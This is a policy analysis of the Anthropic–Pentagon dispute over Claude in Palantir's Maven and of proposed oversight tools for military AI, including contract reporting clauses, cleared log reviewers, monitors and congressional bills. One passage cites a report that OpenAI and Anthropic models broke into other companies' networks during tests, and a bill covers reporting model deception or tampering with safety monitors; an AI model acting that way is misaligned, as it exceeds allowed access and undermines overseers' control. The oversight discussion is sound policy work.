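Palantir may already have made Anthropic replaceable. Palantir's software held the data connections, access rights and tools, so the Pentagon could change the model without rebuilding Maven. Maven's users kept the same product, and their number grew during the same months. If so, a developer that reaches the military through an integrator gives up much of its bargaining power when it signs the agreement.

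The opposite reading is that the Pentagon's dependence on one model gave Anthropic temporary power. Hegseth announced that he would exclude Anthropic as a security risk, yet required it to keep serving the Pentagon. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Officials would have had little reason to do any of this if the Pentagon could have replaced Claude in a week.

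The timetable supports each reading for a different period. In February, the Pentagon had no other model ready on its classified systems, and Palantir's software could not supply one by itself. The Pentagon first had to reach agreements with other developers, get their models onto approved clouds and test them. Palantir's software then made the last step easier. Competition between developers did more than the integrator to make Claude replaceable, because even the most flexible software would not have helped if no other company had offered a model of similar quality.

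Even in February, Anthropic could not or would not use much of its power. It could not switch off the copies of Claude on classified networks, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon leave. Anthropic refused to drop the two bans, and it lost the customer without getting them into a new contract. A Pentagon official told Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Those companies could see what might happen to a supplier that refused.

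Palantir took the smallest risk of the three. It had to rebuild parts of its product, but the Pentagon never threatened its contract, and the company ended up with several suppliers instead of one. The Pentagon may now depend on Palantir more than it ever depended on Anthropic. Replacing a model took about seven months, while the rest of Maven stayed in place. Replacing Maven would also mean moving the data connections and access rights and retraining more than 100,000 users. Nobody has tried this, so the effort required is unknown, but it would almost certainly be greater.

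A developer can also regain power by building something its competitors lack. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and the District Court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The government was seeking access to Mythos, for which it apparently had no substitute, even as it removed another Anthropic model because it had found substitutes.

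## What could give developers or the public a view of military use?

The government may need a model like Mythos badly enough to offer its developer good terms, but the developer would still see little of what happens on a classified network. Senators proposed several remedies in 2026, but developers and the public would learn much less from their bills than Pentagon officials and members of Congress would. The annual defense bill, which could make some of these proposals law, was still in dispute in mid-November.

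Developers or the public could get a better view of military use through contract terms, reviewers on the classified network, published summaries, repeated testing, or oversight by Congress and inspectors general. The table shows how each would address the main obstacles.

| Method | Air-gapped network | Secrecy rules | Several layers of contract | "Any lawful use" clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, notice and audit terms in every contract | Works if someone inside sends the notice | The notice must leave out operational details | Fails if one company omits the terms | Removes limits stricter than the law, but could leave the duty to give notice |
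| Cleared reviewers on the network | Works | Works, but reviewers cannot share most of what they learn | Needs access to the integrator's logs | Reviewers can check only whether a use was lawful |
| Summaries of kinds of use | Works after an official releases them | Officials may withhold categories | Needs the same categories from every company | Works, because it restricts nothing |
| Approvals that expire | Works | Works | Works if testers examine the whole system | Works, if the law or the Pentagon requires the tests |
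| Congress and inspectors general | Works | Works for people with clearances, but the public sees little | Works, because oversight applies to the Pentagon directly | Works, and Congress can change what is lawful |

### Putting the same terms in every contract

Besides having an integrator pass on its usage limits, Anthropic could ask it to report violations and open its records to an auditor. Anthropic would then learn of forbidden uses from a company that can see them. But an integrator that can choose among several models has little reason to agree, and the Pentagon may prefer a developer that asks for less. In her July letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped their agreements with other companies would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

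If each developer negotiates alone, a strict one is likely to lose business to a lenient one. A rule for all suppliers would remove this disadvantage, and Congress has already made one for security in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to apply common security practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). These practices address insider threats, poisoned data and tampering. They would not reveal a customer's forbidden use, but Congress could require notice of such uses through a similar rule.

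The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 2, comes fairly close to providing a view of military use. It would put a reporting clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts, including those for hosting and integration, and give the Pentagon 90 days to add the clause to existing contracts. A company that develops or provides a frontier model would have 72 hours to report stolen weights, a compromised supply chain, or an unauthorized change to a system prompt, safety filter or monitor. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying new model behavior, such as deception.

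These reports would go to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees in Congress. Nobody would have to tell the developer about a problem an integrator found. The bill does not specify whether a prime contractor must include the clause in its subcontracts, so it is unclear whether a developer that supplied only an integrator would have to report anything.

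A duty to give notice would not give suppliers the veto that Hegseth objected to, because the model would keep running while the report was being sent. Tech Policy Press describes a broader fear that contractors could shut off or restrict defense systems for arbitrary reasons. To address that fear, the contract could forbid the developer to interrupt service in response to a report. The developer would keep only the options it already has, such as declining to supply the next version.

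### Following one warning through the system

Suppose an intelligence office buys phone location data from a commercial broker. Over three days, it uses an integrator's software to send a model 6,000 requests to match phones with home addresses in Ohio. The developer's agreement with the integrator forbids tracking Americans, and a monitor gives the requests high risk scores. If the monitor works like Claude Gov's, the scores go into a record that the developer cannot see and that perhaps nobody reads.

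Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to identify people in the United States across several datasets, track them, or map their contacts. It would allow exceptions for cyber defense, for specific and credible threats to military personnel or bases, and for people who consent.

Yet the integrator would probably not have to report the use. The bill's reporting clause covers theft, tampering, technical flaws and dangerous behavior by the model. In this case the model did what the analyst asked, and nobody broke into it. The defense secretary could add other kinds of incident, but would not have to. If the analyst had switched off the monitor without permission, the integrator would have had to report that within 72 hours.

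A stronger clause would add forbidden uses to the list and name the people who must read the warning. It could work like this:

1. The integrator's cleared staff preserve the logs and check for an obvious false alarm.
2. They alert a Pentagon reviewer outside the office's chain of command.
3. The reviewer reads the requests, asks the office for its legal authority and decides whether the use broke the limit. If it did, the reviewer can order the office to stop.
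4. The reviewer sends the developer an unclassified notice with the limit involved, the version of the model and whether the use has stopped.
5. The Pentagon sends a fuller, classified account to Congress.

An official can clear the notice for release and send it from another system, so it can get out of an air-gapped network. But officials could classify the notice, so the clause would have to list in advance the few facts that the developer always receives. With those facts the developer could ask for an explanation or improve the monitor, but it would not learn whom the office was tracking.

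False alarms would be a serious problem. If each of Maven's 100,000 or so users sent ten requests a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 21 full-time reviewers. Alerting reviewers to patterns, such as thousands of similar requests from one office, would make more sense than alerting them to every suspicious sentence.

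An "any lawful use" clause could stop the process at the third step. In Anthropic's case in the appeals court in Washington, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed a brief, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which argues that no statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. A reviewer who asked only whether the search in Ohio was lawful might therefore approve it, and the developer would hear nothing.

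A statutory limit avoids this problem because it changes what counts as lawful. It also binds the Pentagon directly, however many companies stand between the developer and the user. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense act would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

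### Cleared reviewers on the classified network

The exact text of users' requests is the information least likely to leave a classified network, but a reviewer with a clearance can read it there. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on June 8, would require certain weapon systems to use technology and data that Pentagon staff with the right clearance can audit. They would also have to keep records of the data behind each target, the software's reasoning and the actions of human operators. A reviewer could then see whether an officer had opened the reports behind a recommendation or approved it within seconds.

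Schiff's bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action, but it is debatable whether Maven counts as a weapon system. Gillibrand's bill covers Maven more clearly, because it applies to AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, including by combining intelligence. It would require the Pentagon to have logs good enough for investigations and a way to monitor such a system continuously before using it in operations.

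The reviewer would also need the integrator's cooperation. Tech Policy Press argues that licensing Maven from Palantir discourages the military from developing its own expertise. Without that expertise, Pentagon reviewers might have to rely on Palantir's tools to read Palantir's logs. If Maven exports its logs the way Palantir's general product does, the export could omit some actions by automated accounts. A contract for in-network review should therefore give reviewers access to the original records, not only an export.

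Heidy Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest when companies report their own risks, and she told The Intercept that independent assessments would serve the public better. In her view, AI companies subvert democratic processes when they decide on risks with "life-or-death consequences". She also doubted the companies' competence, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests.

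Khlaaf's argument is at least as strong when applied to the law of war. To judge whether a strike was lawful, a reviewer has to know what the commander knew, how valuable the target was and how many civilians were likely to die. An AI company's staff have no special training in this and usually wouldn't have access to the necessary military intelligence. Khlaaf's objection also applies to Gillibrand's bill, because developers would have to decide whether their own models' behavior was serious enough to report. The Pentagon would give them examples, but a company could still be reluctant to report a fault if doing so might lose it a contract.

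Reviewers may need the developer's help to work out why a model made a mistake. A military lawyer or inspector could judge the use, while an engineer from the developer with a security clearance explains the fault. OpenAI says it already has cleared safety researchers working with the Pentagon, though it is not known what they are allowed to read. A reviewer on the Pentagon's payroll is not fully independent, so it matters whether anyone outside the department receives the findings.

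### Summaries of how the military uses a model

The Pentagon already publishes some figures about its use of AI. In May it said that more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Warren complained that these figures showed only how much people were using AI. The Pentagon could break down the same totals by use, such as translation, writing software, summarizing reports, selecting targets and analyzing data about Americans.

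A developer could learn a lot from such a table without learning which operations were involved. For example, if the share of requests about targets rose from 2 to 9 percent after a new version arrived, the developer would know to test that kind of work more thoroughly.

Existing law offers a model for this breakdown, though neither Gillibrand's bill nor Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require it. Section 1061 of the 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, this notice must be unclassified and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The Pentagon can put classified details in an annex. Another section requires each intelligence agency to track how effective, safe and fair its AI is,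 according to Lawfare, so some agencies should soon have material for a summary.

Summaries are easy to manipulate, however. An office could label a request about a target as "analysis", and two integrators might count the same work differently. Small numbers could also reveal secrets. A sudden increase in translations from one language might reveal a planned operation, so the Pentagon would probably have to delay publication. Routine totals would rarely point to a particular abuse, whereas Microsoft had a specific accusation to check in its 2025 review of its Israeli customer.

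Summaries are the easiest of these methods to reconcile with secrecy and with "any lawful use", because they don't restrict what anyone does. For the same reason, they would protect people only if a developer, a journalist or a member of Congress noticed something odd and someone with more power followed up.

### Approvals that expire

Kelly's bill would require new tests of some autonomous weapons after any significant software update or change in the environment where they operate. Schiff's bill would have officials monitor weapon systems continuously to find out when they need more testing or another legal review.

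Under Gillibrand's bill, the Pentagon would need Congress to approve by name any autonomous weapon that the bill otherwise prohibits. The approval would expire after three years, and to renew it, the defense secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within the approved limits.

Three years is much too long for an approval to last when the Pentagon may replace a language model within months. It would be better for approval to lapse whenever someone changes the model or connects a tool that lets it do something new. Testers would then have to examine the new combination before anyone used it. They would see trial results, not what users later did with the system, but would at least know the tool existed.

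Frequent retesting would make Hegseth's 30-day target for new models harder to meet, and a slow approval process could encourage offices to keep an older, weaker model. Current law sets an even slower schedule. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that developers release new frontier models many times a year.

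The same section defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, which easily covers Maven but would exclude a tool that 40 people use to plan secret raids. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have only a few users. They also suggest giving any detailed new law on autonomous weapons its own expiry date, one or two years away, so that Congress has to correct rules that do not work.

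Testing also needs money and staff. The Senate committee's draft gives much of the work to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### What Congress has asked and what it might require

Members of Congress can ask about military AI without passing a new law. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on March 23 about the "any lawful use" policy and the new contract terms the Pentagon was demanding. Two days later, Senator Mark Warner and other senators asked AI companies what duty a company would have to tell Congress about unlawful uses of its products, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). A developer with no access to the logs could report little under such a duty. The integrator might be able to report more, but it would be reporting on its own customer.

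Warren (2026) wrote to companies with Pentagon agreements on July 2 to ask for their terms, and to Hegseth again on July 6. Besides the contracts themselves, she asked Hegseth:

- whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February and May
- whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of selecting targets, and how it checks the results
- whether it uses AI to analyze purchased data that includes Americans
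- whether the contracts allow "incidental" surveillance, meaning the collection of Americans' data during a search for someone else
- how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given task

Warren asked for answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. No answer appears to be public. When DefenseScoop asked about her earlier letter on xAI's contract, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department replies directly to the author, so an unpublished reply may exist.

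Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to give Congress some of this information. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve in writing high-risk uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before it first used each category of system in operations, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would describe the mission, tests, safeguards and people accountable. The committees, unlike developers, could then call witnesses, refuse funding or change the law.

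Kelly's bill concentrates on learning from mistakes. It would create a central record of failures and near misses, modeled on the systems airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. The record would include cases where AI chose a target that the commander did not intend or the rules did not allow, even if nobody fired. Operators could report concerns about a system's reliability without fear of punishment. If Maven recommended the school in Minab, that strike would probably belong in the record. Congress would receive a classified briefing on trends twice a year. But the bill does not require the Pentagon to share its findings with developers, so Anthropic might still not learn whether Claude had made an error.

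Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, can also investigate a particular use and may not need a new law. In a 2022 press release that ACLU and CDT cite, Senator Ron Wyden called on watchdogs to investigate agencies' warrantless purchases of Americans' browsing data. An inspector general can ask for the Pentagon's records no matter which company built the software. But the defense secretary can block an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, in which case Congress must receive an explanation.

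Kelly's ideas have advanced further than Gillibrand's reporting clause. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense act. The draft mostly follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons but includes substantial parts of Kelly's. It would require records of how systems select targets and a central record of incidents. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text. The House Armed Services Committee has separately proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

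The disputes that have delayed the defense act are mostly about other things. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version in July because they opposed the war with Iran. The vote was 50 to 46, and the motion needed 60 (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).
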